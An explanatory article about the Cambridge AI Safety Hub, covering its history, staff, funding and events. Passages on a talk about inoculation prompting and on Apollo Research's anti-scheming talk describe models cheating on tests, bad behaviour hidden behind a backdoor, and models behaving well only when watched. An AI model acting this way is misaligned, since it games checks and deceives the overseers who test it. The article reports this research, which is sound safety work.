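# Cambridge AI Safety Hub: reading groups, talks, retreats and hackathons

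## What the Cambridge AI Safety Hub is and how its events are organised

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) is a group of students, researchers and professionals in Cambridge, England, who work on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It began in September 2022. It runs courses, a research mentorship programme and a changing set of events: paper discussions, residential weekends, talks, socials, project groups and hackathons. A small paid staff organises the events from an office on Sidney Street, in the city centre.

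The Cambridge AI Safety Hub's home page defines AI safety as the problem of ensuring that AI systems "don't cause catastrophic failures" as they become more powerful and complex. The emphasis on catastrophe distinguishes this use of the term from ordinary product safety. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Mission* justifies having a group on two grounds. The first is that AI capabilities are growing much faster than anyone's understanding of how the systems work, so a powerful system whose aims differ from those its makers intended (a "misaligned" system) could do enormous harm. The second is that very few people work on preventing this. Anyone who accepts both claims has a reason to recruit and train more people, and a university town is an obvious place to do it.

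Hannah Erlebach, the first organiser, gave a more local reason in 2023: Cambridge already had many AI safety researchers, particularly in the laboratory of the machine learning researcher David Krueger, so students could meet people who did the work for a living. When advertising for staff, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2025) described its goal as a pipeline that takes people from interest in the subject to jobs in it. The events are part of that pipeline, which is why some welcome complete newcomers while others assume that everyone has done the reading.

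The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) has varied in its emphasis on technical and policy work. Its mission statement puts technical research first, while its entry on the website of the Cambridge students' union, which lists it as a society, gives technical research and policy equal weight. That entry was still online in August 2026.

CAISH also teaches courses, including the six-week programme described in Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*. It runs Mentorship for Alignment Researchers (MARS), which matches students and early-career researchers with experienced ones. These programmes take weeks or months, while most of the events last an evening or a weekend. CAISH is separate from the Cambridge AI Social, a non-profit talk series in the same city described on Talks.cam's *Cambridge AI Social* page. It is also separate from the groups in Cambridge, Massachusetts, such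 as the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a partner in FAR.AI's *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* of September 2026.

### Origins and staff

Erlebach wrote in July 2023 that CAISH had started the previous September. By July it had run introductory reading groups on a standard curriculum (AI Safety Fundamentals), two machine learning bootcamps and a programme of supervised group projects. The projects may have had separate funding. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended £21,200 to Cambridge Effective Altruism for "Cambridge AI Safety Labs", a programme of several weeks that would pair students with experienced supervisors. This description fits the group projects, but the grant listing does not mention CAISH, so the connection is a guess.

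Erlebach was the only full-time organiser until the summer of 2023, when she stepped down and invited one person or a group to take over. Successors were to apply for their own funding through an Open Philanthropy fellowship for university group organisers. By February 2025 CAISH had the equivalent of two full-time staff and wanted a third, according to its job application form, *CAISH Full-Time Leadership*. One of the two was a co-director, Harrison, who had been in the post for about six months.

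The July 2025 advertisement was for a technical programme manager, paid £50,000 to £56,000 a year, whose duties would include helping to organise "workshops, speaker events, lab meetings, journal clubs, and other community events". This was third in a list of five duties, after the research programmes and the design of workshops. The contract was for six to twelve months, with an intention to renew.

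Justin Dollman became co-director in October 2025, according to his CV, which still listed the post in June 2026. In April 2026 he also signed *Summer research fellowship for computer science students* (Dollman, 2026), an invitation to students at an American university. The leadership may have changed again since then, as Dollman writes in *About Me* that he will resume his doctorate in political science in mid-to-late 2026. CAISH does not appear to have announced a departure or a successor, and it is unclear who leads it in December 2026.

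Short contracts and frequent changes of leadership make it harder to establish what CAISH currently does. When recruiting a colleague in early 2025, Harrison said that one attraction of the job was that an organiser can run whatever programme they think will have the most impact, with almost no constraints. That was a sales pitch, but CAISH has tried many formats in four years, which partly supports the claim. A format that depends on one organiser's enthusiasm can easily disappear when that organiser leaves, so a description from 2024 is weak evidence about 2026.

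### Meridian and the Sidney Street office

CAISH works from the office of Meridian, which also employs CAISH's staff. In a post from around the start of 2025, Meridian described itself as a community and workspace for people working on large global problems. The biggest group worked on AI safety, and others worked on biosecurity, global health, animal welfare and a few other areas. Meridian had more than 100 members and 30 standing desks, and membership was free because Open Philanthropy paid for it.

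Meridian grew out of Effective Altruism Cambridge, the local branch of a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Companies House's *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* shows that the company dates from 30 September 2021, a year before CAISH, and was called Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC until 8 May 2024. (A CIC, or community interest company, is a British form of company for social purposes.) Companies House's *Filing history for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* shows that it moved its registered office from Anglesey, in Wales, to 53-54 Sidney Street in March 2023.

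In early 2025 Harrison told applicants that Meridian would give them operational support and that Meridian Impact CIC would be their employer. The July advertisement describes CAISH as "housed under Meridian Cambridge". CAISH therefore has its own name, website and leadership, while Meridian runs the payroll and provides the premises. CAISH is also listed as a student society. Because of this arrangement, a CAISH social may appear online as an event "presented by Meridian", and telling the two organisations' events apart takes some care.

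People attending events at the CAISH office enter from Market Passage, around the corner from Sidney Street, and take the stairs to the second floor. In February 2025, CAISH warned job applicants that there was no lift and that it would find it difficult to accommodate people with limited mobility.

Richard Moulange and Glen Webster became directors of Meridian on 6 May 2026, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi on 15 May, according to CorpSignals' *Meridian Impact Cic*, a commercial copy of company filings. The page still gives the address as Sidney Street and lists ten employees across all of Meridian's projects, though CorpSignals warns that its figures are rounded and may be wrong. It is unknown whether the new directors have changed CAISH's events.

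### Funding

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £164,884 (about $209,765) to support CAISH's events, programmes, fellowships, retreats, salaries and other expenses.

The grant later grew. Open Philanthropy's updated listing, *Cambridge AI Safety Hub*, gives the amount as £298,384, or $589,903, with a note that it changed in May 2025. These figures do not match, because they imply an exchange rate of almost two dollars to the pound, while the original grant's figures imply 1.27. Subtracting the original $209,765 from $589,903 leaves $380,138, which is what £298,384 comes to at a rate of 1.27. Someone may have converted the new total correctly and then added it to the old dollar figure, counting the first grant twice.

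£298,384 could also be a second award on top of the first, which would make the total £463,268 and the dollar figure correct. The double count seems more likely, because it makes the increase exactly £133,500, and funders tend to add round sums. In that case, the grant is worth about $380,000.

Open Philanthropy does not publish a breakdown of the grant or the period it covers, so the amount spent on events is unknown. Salaries probably took a large part. CAISH advertised salaries of £45,000 to £56,000 in early 2025. At that rate, two people would cost £90,000 to £112,000 a year before pension contributions and employer's tax, which is more than half of the original grant.

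Meridian has a separate, larger grant of £717,807 over three years, about £239,000 a year, for events, programmes, fellowships, retreats, office expenses and staff (Open Philanthropy, *Meridian*, 2024). A CAISH evening on Sidney Street may therefore use one grant for the organiser's time and the other for the room. This makes the cost of any single event very hard to work out, even though nearly all the known money comes from one funder.

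### Kinds of event

Two event formats are mainly for people already connected to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH). CAISH's *Membership Application* describes regular sessions in which members read papers with an invited researcher; applicants should already know the basics of the field. CAISH's *Overnight Workshops* describes two residential weekends a year, with free food and accommodation.

The other formats are easier to join. Meridian's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* advertises a weekly social where "new faces" are always welcome, and Meridian's *CAISH x Cam Biosecurity Hub* advertises a talk followed by questions and food. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *CAISH Start-of-Term Social RSVP* is for a gathering at the beginning of term where staff present the term's courses and events. CAISH has also held larger talks by well-known guests, such as the one in Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *[CAISH] Matt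 Clifford on AI and Power*. For people who want to make something, it has offered working groups, small teams that pursue their own project over a term.

| Event | Who may attend | How often | Source and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members' meeting | Members, whom CAISH admits by application | "Regular", with no stated interval | Cambridge AI Safety Hub, undated, probably before February 2025 |
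| Overnight workshop | Members, participants in CAISH programmes, invited professionals and academics | Twice a year, in winter and spring | Cambridge AI Safety Hub, early 2025 |
| Weekly social | Anyone who registers | Weekly | Meridian, autumn 2025 |
| Talk with social | Anyone who registers | Occasional | Meridian, autumn 2025 |
| Start-of-term social | Newcomers and people already involved | At the start of term | Cambridge AI Safety Hub, autumn 2025 |
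| Large invited talk | Anyone who registers | Occasional | Cambridge AI Safety Hub, undated, after November 2023 |
| Working group | Anyone who replies to the invitation | Wednesday afternoons in Lent term | Cambridge AI Safety Hub, year not stated |

Two of these dates are inferences. The membership page was probably written before February 2025, because it lists the UK AI Safety Institute among past members' employers and the British government renamed the institute that month. The talk invitation probably dates from soon after the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, because it describes Matt Clifford as recently the Prime Minister's representative for the summit. An outside organisation, Apart Research, runs the weekend hackathons, and a local group provides the room.

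### Three short terms

Cambridge teaches in three terms: Michaelmas from October, Lent from January and Easter from late April. Undergraduates have their teaching in the part of each term called Full Term. According to Emmanuel College's *Term Dates*, Full Term in 2025/26 ran from 7 October to 5 December, from 20 January to 20 March and from 28 April to 19 June. That is 173 days, less than half the year. The dates for 2026/27 are each a day earlier. Postgraduates keep to a longer year and the professionals in the group have no terms, but a weekly event that depends on undergraduates can run for about eight weeks before they leave.

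An organiser also has to recruit within those eight weeks. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *CAISH hiring AI Safety Policy Fellowship facilitators* lists a policy reading group running for six weeks of Lent term, from the week of 5 February to the week of 11 March, dates that fit 2024. Full Term in Lent begins in the middle of January, so this left a couple of weeks to advertise and sort people into cohorts, and almost no spare time at the end. The start-of-term social also helps to recruit people early, since anyone who hears about a course in the fifth week has missed most of it. Working groups run for a term and end with prizes for the best projects.

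The winter overnight workshop avoids the problem by taking place in early to mid-January, before teaching starts. However, at Emmanuel the normal period of residence for Lent 2026 began on 14 January, so an undergraduate attending a workshop in the first days of the month would have had to return to Cambridge before their room was ordinarily available. Free accommodation for the weekend partly solves this. Easter term, when most undergraduates have examinations, seems to be quiet, as none of the events in the table has a firm date in it.

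MARS runs in the summer. In an April 2026 notice, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) told Oxford's mathematics students that the programme's in-person week would move to Oxford that year, in mid-July, "despite 'Cambridge' in our name". It gave no reason for the move. Dollman told the American students that participants would begin their projects there and continue remotely through September. CAISH would fly some of these students over.

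## Paper discussions and overnight workshops for members

Applicants for membership of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) must show "good knowledge of AI safety". CAISH gives its own introductory fellowship as an example of how to gain this, so applicants who learned the subject elsewhere can presumably get in too. CAISH does not seem to publish its number of members or its acceptance rate.

Members mostly benefit by getting priority for office space, the winter workshop, research programmes and machine learning bootcamps. How much this is worth depends on how scarce places are. Members also meet former members, who work at organisations such as the UK AI Safety Institute, DeepMind and Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory in California. CAISH does not give the total number of former members, so it is unclear from this list how often membership leads to a job.

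### Members' meetings

CAISH names four researchers who have come to discuss papers with its members:

- David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge
- Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who works on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a neural network)
- Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception
- Alan Chan of GovAI, a research centre on AI policy

CAISH does not appear to have published the papers they discussed, the dates of their visits or the number of people who came.

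The list is also old. Krueger's laboratory was one of Hannah Erlebach's reasons for having a group in Cambridge, but in July 2024 he told a panel that he would return to the University of Montreal that September (transcribed in *Current Issues in AI Safety*, 2024). Hobbhahn was scheduled to give a talk in Cambridge in autumn 2025 about training models not to scheme, but the calendar on the events website Luma lists UK AI Forum as the host.

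The meetings have probably continued. Cambridge SU's entry for CAISH, still online in August 2026, lists "regular paper discussion meetings" among the group's main activities, but it may not have been updated for some time. CAISH's July 2025 job advertisement mentions journal clubs, so the group was at least planning paper discussions then.

### A session on inoculation prompting

The best-documented CAISH paper discussion was a 2026 session in Meridian's speaker series *How do we solve alignment?*, which CAISH did not describe as a members' meeting. CAISH asked people about their background in AI safety before approving their registration, assigned a reading and provided food. Thirteen people attended. Members' meetings are probably similar.

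Henry Colbert, a fellow of the ERA research programme, spoke about a defence against emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and the model starts to behave badly in unrelated situations too.

The defence is called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns to write code that cheats on its tests. The developers keep the examples of cheating in the training data, but add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for it, such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". When they later use the model without the instruction, it cheats less than it would have after ordinary training on the same examples.

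Colbert (2026), *Inoculation prompting open questions and my research*, the post that CAISH set as reading, suggests that this works because the model learns to misbehave only when a prompt calls for it. One objection is that the training would then have put the bad behaviour behind a "backdoor" without removing it, and a user who finds the right words may be able to bring it back. Colbert cites 2026 work by Riché and colleagues, who found that this mechanism accounts for only part of the effect.

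Colbert was trying to combine inoculation with filtered pretraining, in which developers select text for the first stage of training with more examples of good AI and fewer of evil AI. Filtering makes a model better behaved in general but does not prevent emergent misalignment, so the two methods could complement each other. But they could also interfere, because inoculation works best when the added instruction strongly draws out the bad behaviour, and that may be harder to do in a model trained mostly on examples of good AI. Colbert expected some interference, and wrote that a large amount would make him more pessimistic about inoculation in general, because it would suggest that the technique does not combine well with others.

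Colbert also listed questions he had decided not to pursue. Nobody can tell in advance which inoculation prompts will work, but he thought that searching for good ones could take a long time for little gain. He was also not testing the method against power-seeking, self-preservation or scheming, which he considers the most dangerous behaviours. Developers cannot reliably draw these out during fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether an inoculation has worked.

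This is good material for a discussion because a well-informed audience could still change what a researcher does next. Colbert published the post partly to invite criticism of his priorities. It was his first blog post, and the first of four he planned to write for CAISH's Alignment Desk accelerator. To contribute, a listener would have to know what fine-tuning is and why a backdoor matters, which is presumably why CAISH asked about people's background. Nobody seems to have published notes of what the thirteen people said.

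Meridian's *How do we solve alignment?* advertises another, less technical session under the same title, a talk by Gaurav Yadav on whether advanced AI will concentrate power in a few hands. He planned to present the arguments that it might, explain why he was somewhat sceptical, and invite the audience to criticise his view. This session also required approval, but the suggested preparation was only a podcast and an article that "might be worth" people's time.

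### Earlier reading groups in Cambridge

Cambridge had an AI safety reading group five years before CAISH. The Engineering Safe AI seminar first met on 18 October 2017 in the university's Engineering Department, where Beth Barnes of the Computer Laboratory spoke. According to Talks.cam's *Engineering Safe AI seminar group*, each weekly meeting would begin with a short presentation of a paper from OpenAI, DeepMind or a university, followed by questions and discussion. The organisers hoped the meetings would lead to research collaborations. They said a basic understanding of machine learning would be helpful, and provided free pizza.

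The group read new work as it came out. In January 2018 Barnes spoke about amplification, which Talks.cam's *Amplification and dialogue as mechanisms for safe advanced AI* (2018) describes as starting with a trusted core system and making it more capable while keeping it safe. A February session covered a set of simple environments from DeepMind for testing whether an AI agent behaves safely. The notice, Talks.cam's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2018), said no prior knowledge of AI safety was needed. In May Barnes presented a new proposal from OpenAI in which, according to Talks.cam's *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), two AI agents argue with each other while a human judges, so that the human can supervise systems whose actions would be hard to check unaided.

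The group's second year began with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The reading in Talks.cam's *Motivation for this group, Goodhart's Law* (2018) included Steven Kerr's essay on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another, and a paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that classifies the ways the law operates. The session started at 17:00, but anyone who had already done the reading could come at 17:30, so the first half hour was apparently for reading.

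Talks.cam lists 38 sessions: 18 in the first academic year, 19 in the second and one in the third. Adrià Garriga Alonso, also the contact for the series, spoke at ten of them, so the group seems to have depended heavily on him. The regular sessions stopped in June 2019. In January 2020 Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gave a talk that the organisers billed on Talks.cam as the launch of "a new series of AI safety meetups", with reading groups to follow. The archive lists nothing later, possibly because Britain's first coronavirus lockdown began less than eight weeks after the talk.

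By November 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a local discussion group that met to talk about a paper or blog post. It may have grown out of the planned meetups, though the connection is unclear. Organisers at Effective Altruism Cambridge later wrote that the group worked badly for nearly everyone. It was unclear whether people needed to know machine learning, and beginners had nowhere else in the city to go. Keen newcomers came but left because they lacked the background. Regulars had large, differing gaps in their knowledge. The most expert people learned little, and their experience varied with who else came.

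Richard Ngo, who had spoken at Engineering Safe AI as a Cambridge student, offered to write a curriculum. It became AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course on the safety of artificial general intelligence in which small groups discussed set readings each week with a facilitator. After a trial in early 2021, the summer round took 168 participants and 28 facilitators from around the world. The organisers ranked people by AI safety knowledge, machine learning experience and career stage, and grouped similar people together. About 120 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions.

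The people who criticised the old discussion group were also recruiting for the course that grew out of it, so they had some reason to dwell on its faults, and they gave no attendance figures. Still, the problem they described is plausible for any open reading group in a subject with no standard degree. CAISH's membership rule addresses it in a similar way. People learn the basics first, often on a course, and then join a discussion where everyone else has done the same.

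### Overnight workshops

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub's overnight workshops usually run from Friday evening to Monday morning. The Hub covers the costs, probably in part from its Open Philanthropy grant.

Researchers give talks and lead walkthroughs of their research, and participants have small-group discussions and "speed meetings", presumably short conversations with one person after another. The sessions cover research in both technical alignment and policy. CAISH leaves plenty of time for socialising and outdoor activities, and says people can make what they want of the programme.

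Past guest speakers came from DeepMind, Apollo Research, Conjecture (an alignment company), the Ada Lovelace Institute (which studies the effects of data and AI on society) and the Alignment Research Center (a non-profit in California). All but the last have offices in London, about an hour away by train, which makes it easier for a small group to attract speakers. CAISH does not name the speakers or say which years they spoke.

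Only two workshops can be confirmed. CAISH has a photograph captioned "2024 Winter Workshop", and it announced that the winter 2025 workshop had finished, though the same page still listed the 2025 workshop's dates as undecided. CAISH describes a spring workshop as part of its yearly routine, but no dated one has turned up, and the membership page offers priority only for the winter workshop. There is no public record of a 2026 workshop either. "Two a year" may have been an intention that CAISH met only in some years, or CAISH may have held spring workshops by invitation without advertising them.

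Attendance figures and feedback do not seem to be public, so the best evidence on whether such weekends work comes from elsewhere. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, written by organisers in late 2022, describes two retreats with 85 different participants between them. The organisers considered the retreats unusually effective because several people at each said they were now significantly more likely to work on AI alignment or a related field. However, many participants were already among the most engaged people in the groups, and intentions formed at the end of an exciting weekend may not last. Follow-up a year later would provide much better evidence.

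### Whether to close events to newcomers

The Harvard and MIT organisers also came to regret how much time their introductory course had taken away from machine learning training and advanced reading groups. In three months they had gone from about 15 students reading papers together once a week to a course with about 130 participants in 13 groups. About 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote their review. At MIT, advanced meetings started late in the term, which the organisers thought had kept a close community from forming. One of them wrote that experienced members had been left with only a weekly reading meeting and a retreat at the end of the semester, much the same pair of events that CAISH offers its members.

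At Harvard's weekly meeting, members chose the reading by suggesting something in a group chat, often published within the past week. An organiser admitted they had been lucky that this worked. It was possible because the members already shared a background, and the organiser advised groups without one to run something more structured. This supports CAISH's entry requirement, since it is hard to discuss a new paper with people who need the previous five years of research explained.

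When organisers from 13 university groups compared their views, the roughly 15 who voted all agreed that a group should be selective in its membership, hold events only for members and remove people who become inactive. Only one wanted to discuss the question, so they probably spent their time on more controversial ones. I wouldn't give their unanimity much weight, because they all run such groups and nobody asked the applicants they had turned away. The organisers called their conclusions rough early guesses and noted that exclusivity can help on one campus and do harm on another.

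The Harvard and MIT organisers lacked advanced events. Cambridge has held some that were open. In September 2025, for example, a reading group met at the Castle Inn, a pub, to discuss two papers on tracing the computations inside a language model. The notice, Meetup's *#17 Mechanistic interpretability (Part 2 of 2)* (2025), told people to read both in advance, a condition anyone willing to do the work could meet.

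A journal club at the university's Centre for Mathematical Sciences instead had speakers explain the background. Its first meeting started with an overview of the field (Talks.cam, *An Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). By March 2026 it was discussing a paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme, and the notice still included the line "No AI safety background assumed" (Talks.cam, 2026). Mathematicians can probably pick up the technical parts faster than most people, so this approach might not work as well for CAISH.

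Reading during the meeting can also help. The Harvard and MIT organisers lengthened their introductory meetings to two hours so that people could eat and read there, and found that participants understood the material better and had better discussions. Organisers from the 13 groups favoured the practice by nine votes to two. It gives everyone the same text to discuss, though it doesn't make up for years of missing background. Engineering Safe AI seems to have done this with Goodhart's law in 2018.

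Selecting participants is easier to justify for the overnight workshops than for the paper discussions, because each extra person needs a bed, several meals and some of a visiting researcher's limited time. Adding another person to a paper discussion costs almost nothing, so the only good reason to refuse someone is the effect on the conversation.

The main drawback of closed meetings for newcomers is delay. A student on a one-year master's course who arrives in October and takes a six-week introduction will finish near the end of Michaelmas term, with only two terms left to be a member. To reduce this problem, CAISH invites participants in its programmes to the workshops and keeps its weekly social open to all. Newcomers can also start a paper reading group in its working groups. The 2026 speaker series was partly open, since non-members could apply to attend a single evening.

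## Talks and weekly socials

In autumn 2025, a newcomer to Cambridge who knew nothing about AI safety could have found an event to attend almost every week. Meridian's calendar for part of that term lists twenty events. It has no dates, but a weekly coworking session appears three times, so it probably covers about three weeks. CAISH had one event each week, first a joint evening with a biosecurity group and then two ordinary weekly socials.

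Most entries on the calendar were for events run by other organisers. Seven of these were for EA Cambridge, the effective altruism group, and included socials at a taproom. Another seven were for a course on language models and AI agents, held in the Engineering Department. The remaining three were for talks by the UK AI Forum.

### The autumn socials

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) start-of-term social welcomed newcomers and was the obvious first event for them to attend. The CAISH sign-up form has fields for name, email address, academic status and how the person heard about CAISH. The form is undated, so autumn 2025 is a guess.

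The weekly social had no advertised programme. Meridian called it a "relaxed gathering" for students, researchers and professionals working on AI safety in Cambridge, with conversation and networking. The notice also welcomed new faces. People had to register to see the address. Nobody seems to have published attendance figures.

A social with no programme can be hard on newcomers. Lucy and Josh founded an AI safety group at the University of British Columbia, in Vancouver, in 2024. They write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that newcomers to unstructured events often did not know who the organisers were or whom to talk to, and found it hard to leave conversations with strangers.

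At the start of their own launch event, an organiser read out a statement such as "I am hopeful about the development of AI", and people stood somewhere between "agree" and "disagree", then talked to whoever was next to them. This was popular, but sheets of paper around the room with suggested topics worked less well. CAISH may have done something similar without advertising it, and regulars can make up for a lack of structure by introducing people to each other.

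### The evening on AI and biological risk

Richard Moulange spoke at the joint evening with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. At the time, he was the AI–biosecurity policy manager at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, where he worked on reducing the biological risks from advanced AI and on using AI to defend against biological threats. He was also a fellow in a programme for emerging biosecurity leaders at Johns Hopkins University. He became a director of Meridian the following May.

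Meridian advertised a discussion of how AI could lead to bioterrorism, "unprecedented superviruses" and targeted bioweapons. The vivid wording gives little idea of how likely Moulange thought these were. There is no public account of the evening, so it is not certain that it went ahead.

The Chatham House Rule applied. According to the notice, people could use what they heard but could not reveal who said it. The full rule also forbids revealing speakers' affiliations or who else attended. It lets an official or a company researcher speak more freely, because nobody may quote them by name.

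The rule protects people's identities but lets attendees repeat what they hear. This matters in biosecurity, where some technical details are dangerous in themselves, so a speaker who does not want a detail repeated has to leave it out. The rule also would not have stopped anyone from publishing an anonymous summary of the discussion.

### The UK AI Forum's talks

CAISH probably had no formal part in the UK AI Forum's talks. Meridian's calendar credits them to the Forum alone, and none of the notices mentions CAISH. The Forum also had its own calendar of only its own talks, and it used university rooms instead of the Sidney Street office. Meridian may just have been advertising events that its community would like. Someone from CAISH could still have helped, since it is unclear who the individual hosts were.

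The talks still help in understanding CAISH's events, because they drew people from the same city in the same term and the Forum's notices show how many signed up or came. They were part of a series of eight called "Artificial Agency", about AI systems that act with some independence. Events usually included a talk, a discussion and time for networking.

| Talk | Speaker | Number on Luma |
| --- | --- | --- |
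| Third: testing systems of several AI agents | Ruchira Dhar, University of Copenhagen | 33 |
| Fifth: training models not to scheme | Bronson Schoen and Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | 136 |
| Sixth: verifiable safety tests | Chris Schnabl, Pivotal Labs and University of Cambridge | 8, before the event |
| Seventh: the AI Agent Index | Leon Staufer, MATS and University of Cambridge | 27 |
| Eighth: agents and morality | Esther Jaromitski, Queen Mary University | 34 |

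Apollo's talk was the keynote. According to UK AI Forum's *Anti-Scheming*, Schoen and Hobbhahn would present joint work with OpenAI, in which they tried to teach o3 and o4-mini general principles against deception. The method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. The speakers planned to cover how well this worked and how it affected the models' awareness of their situation. That awareness makes the results harder to judge, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being watched. They would also report that people could no longer always understand o3's written reasoning, which makes it harder to check why it behaved as it did.

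The other talks covered a wide range of topics. In UK AI Forum's *Are we testing the right things in multi-agent AI?*, Dhar argued that existing tests lump together unrelated games, treat winning as a measure of cooperation, and pay little attention to risks such as collusion between agents. She wanted tests that start from a theory of cooperation and measure its component skills separately.

Schnabl spoke about how outsiders can trust a developer's safety results. UK AI Forum's *Attestable Audits* describes running the tests on secure hardware, which produces cryptographic evidence that the results are genuine and untampered with. An outside overseer would not have to take the developer's word for them. The method doesn't improve a bad test, so it would complement the kind of work Dhar was proposing.

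Staufer had looked at about 20 widely used AI agents, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding tool Cursor. Some automated simple tasks under constant supervision, while others planned several steps ahead. Users' control ranged from approving every action to having an emergency stop. UK AI Forum's *The AI Agent Index* adds that there was often little public information on how developers managed risk. Jaromitski, a legal researcher, closed the series by proposing limits on how agents may persuade people. UK AI Forum's *AI Agents and Morality* says she would draw these limits from established law, including international criminal law.

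Luma labels these figures "Went", but they may include people who registered but didn't attend. As a rough check, UBC AI Safety in British Columbia had 60 people "Going" on Luma for its October social, while Lucy and Josh say their socials draw between 30 and somewhat over 50. If that social was typical, between half and five-sixths of those registered turned up. At that rate, Apollo's audience would have been roughly 70 to 115 people, which is still large for a technical talk.

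Apollo's keynote does not seem to have made the series more popular. The third talk had 33 people, and the two talks after the keynote with final figures had 27 and 34. At most a quarter of the keynote audience came back for the closing talk. Some of the others may have joined a course or gone to a CAISH social instead, but most people probably came because they had heard of the laboratory and the subject. A group can fill a room by inviting a famous speaker, but it needs another way to attract people to later talks.

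### Talks and socials in 2026

CAISH's main known talks of 2026 are in its *How do we solve alignment?* series. Henry Colbert had spoken on inoculation prompting by 23 May. Gaurav Yadav's talk on the concentration of power was scheduled for 21 June, two days after Full Term ended, so CAISH was apparently not relying on undergraduates for its audience. Meridian wrote in its notice for Yadav's talk that the series had "focused largely on technical research so far", which suggests there were other sessions besides Colbert's.

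Only five people had signed up for Yadav's talk at that point. That number is a poor guide to the eventual audience, because people register late. Staufer's talk seems to have had about seven registrations when it appeared on Meridian's calendar, and it ended with 27.

A forecasting social was much easier for a beginner to join. According to EA Cambridge's *Forecasting Social*, it was open to everyone, required no experience and included food. EA Cambridge presented it at Meridian with CAISH and the Ethics in Mathematics Society, a student group that discusses the harm mathematical work can do. CAISH is in the title, but its contribution is unclear. The social had taken place by August 2026, but the exact date is unknown.

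People would work in small groups on questions such as these:

- How likely is it that someone steals an AI laboratory's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by 2035?
- How likely is it that a pathogen kills 1% of humanity by 2050?
- How likely is it that autonomous battle drones exist by 2040?

After a 15-minute introduction to forecasting, each group had about 45 minutes to research one question and agree on a probability. The groups then spent 20 minutes comparing their reasoning. One technique was to start from a reference class, a set of similar past events. For the pandemic question, a group might count how many outbreaks in recent centuries killed that large a share of the world's population, then adjust for modern medicine and biotechnology. Another technique was to break a question into parts. For instance, a theft of model weights requires someone to attempt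 it and get past the laboratory's security.

Forty-five minutes is too short to produce a reliable forecast, and EA Cambridge said that getting the right answer was not the goal. The format solves the problem Lucy and Josh described by giving strangers something to talk about straight away. Newcomers can also contribute, because nobody in the room knows the answer.

It is unclear whether CAISH's weekly social continued in 2026.

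### Turnout and careers

Well-attended events serve CAISH's pipeline only if some attendees go further. In their first academic year, Lucy and Josh's events averaged more than 30 people, about 50 people took part in their programmes and more than 150 joined the group's online chat. Yet they concluded that organising a university group "doesn't reliably change students' career plans".

Their evidence includes a survey from their introductory course, in which participants rated from one to five how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 in the first session to 3.69 in the seventh, while the median stayed at 3.5.

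Even this small rise may not reflect anyone changing their mind. The survey got 22 responses at the start and 16 at the end. If the six missing people averaged about 2.7 in the first session, their absence alone would account for the whole increase. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether this happened. The rise also came after weeks of two-hour meetings, so a single talk or social would presumably have less effect.

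The group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, in Atlanta, sounds far more successful. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members got paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety that year, which they call an outlier. The group's spring talks had a median of about 45 people in the room and 10 online.

The two groups' results are closer than they sound. Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, or one for every seven people in their first year's programmes. Georgia Tech accepted about 169 people onto its introductory courses, so its 15 placements are roughly one for every eleven. These ratios are crude because the groups counted different things over different periods, and some of the people counted may never have taken a course. Josh was disappointed partly because he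 had hoped that hearing strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to make many students change direction.

Neither group can say how many of these people would have gone into AI safety anyway. Khire and colleagues write that almost everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship, or who seems likely to stay in the field, had shown interest early. This suggests that a group mostly finds people already inclined to do the work and helps them enter the field. That can still be valuable, since an interested student may not know which fellowships exist or whom to ask for advice.

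Khire and colleagues therefore advise organisers to spend most of their spare time on a few highly motivated people. They argue that people need frequent contact to consider a new career, and that organisers cannot give that to everyone. They especially recommend one-to-one conversations. One organiser had dinner with a student, Parv Mahajan, who joined the organising team within about a week and later became chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models. Most such conversations must lead to much less, since the group's leaders have about four with new people every week.

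*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a set of recommendations by another organiser, goes further, arguing that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, groups should prioritise graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years. On this view, a weekly social for curious first-years is a poor use of an organiser's time. If the forecast is wrong, a group that follows this advice will have few experienced students later.

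The Georgia Tech approach does include open events, and its organisers found that talks gave people a low-stakes way to come up and ask questions. But they regretted choosing some speakers who presented their own technical papers, because audiences found these talks narrow and hard to follow. They now want more talks on strategy and on why AI safety matters. Apollo's talk in Cambridge was also about a technical paper and drew the largest known audience of the series, so turnout is a poor guide to how much people understood.

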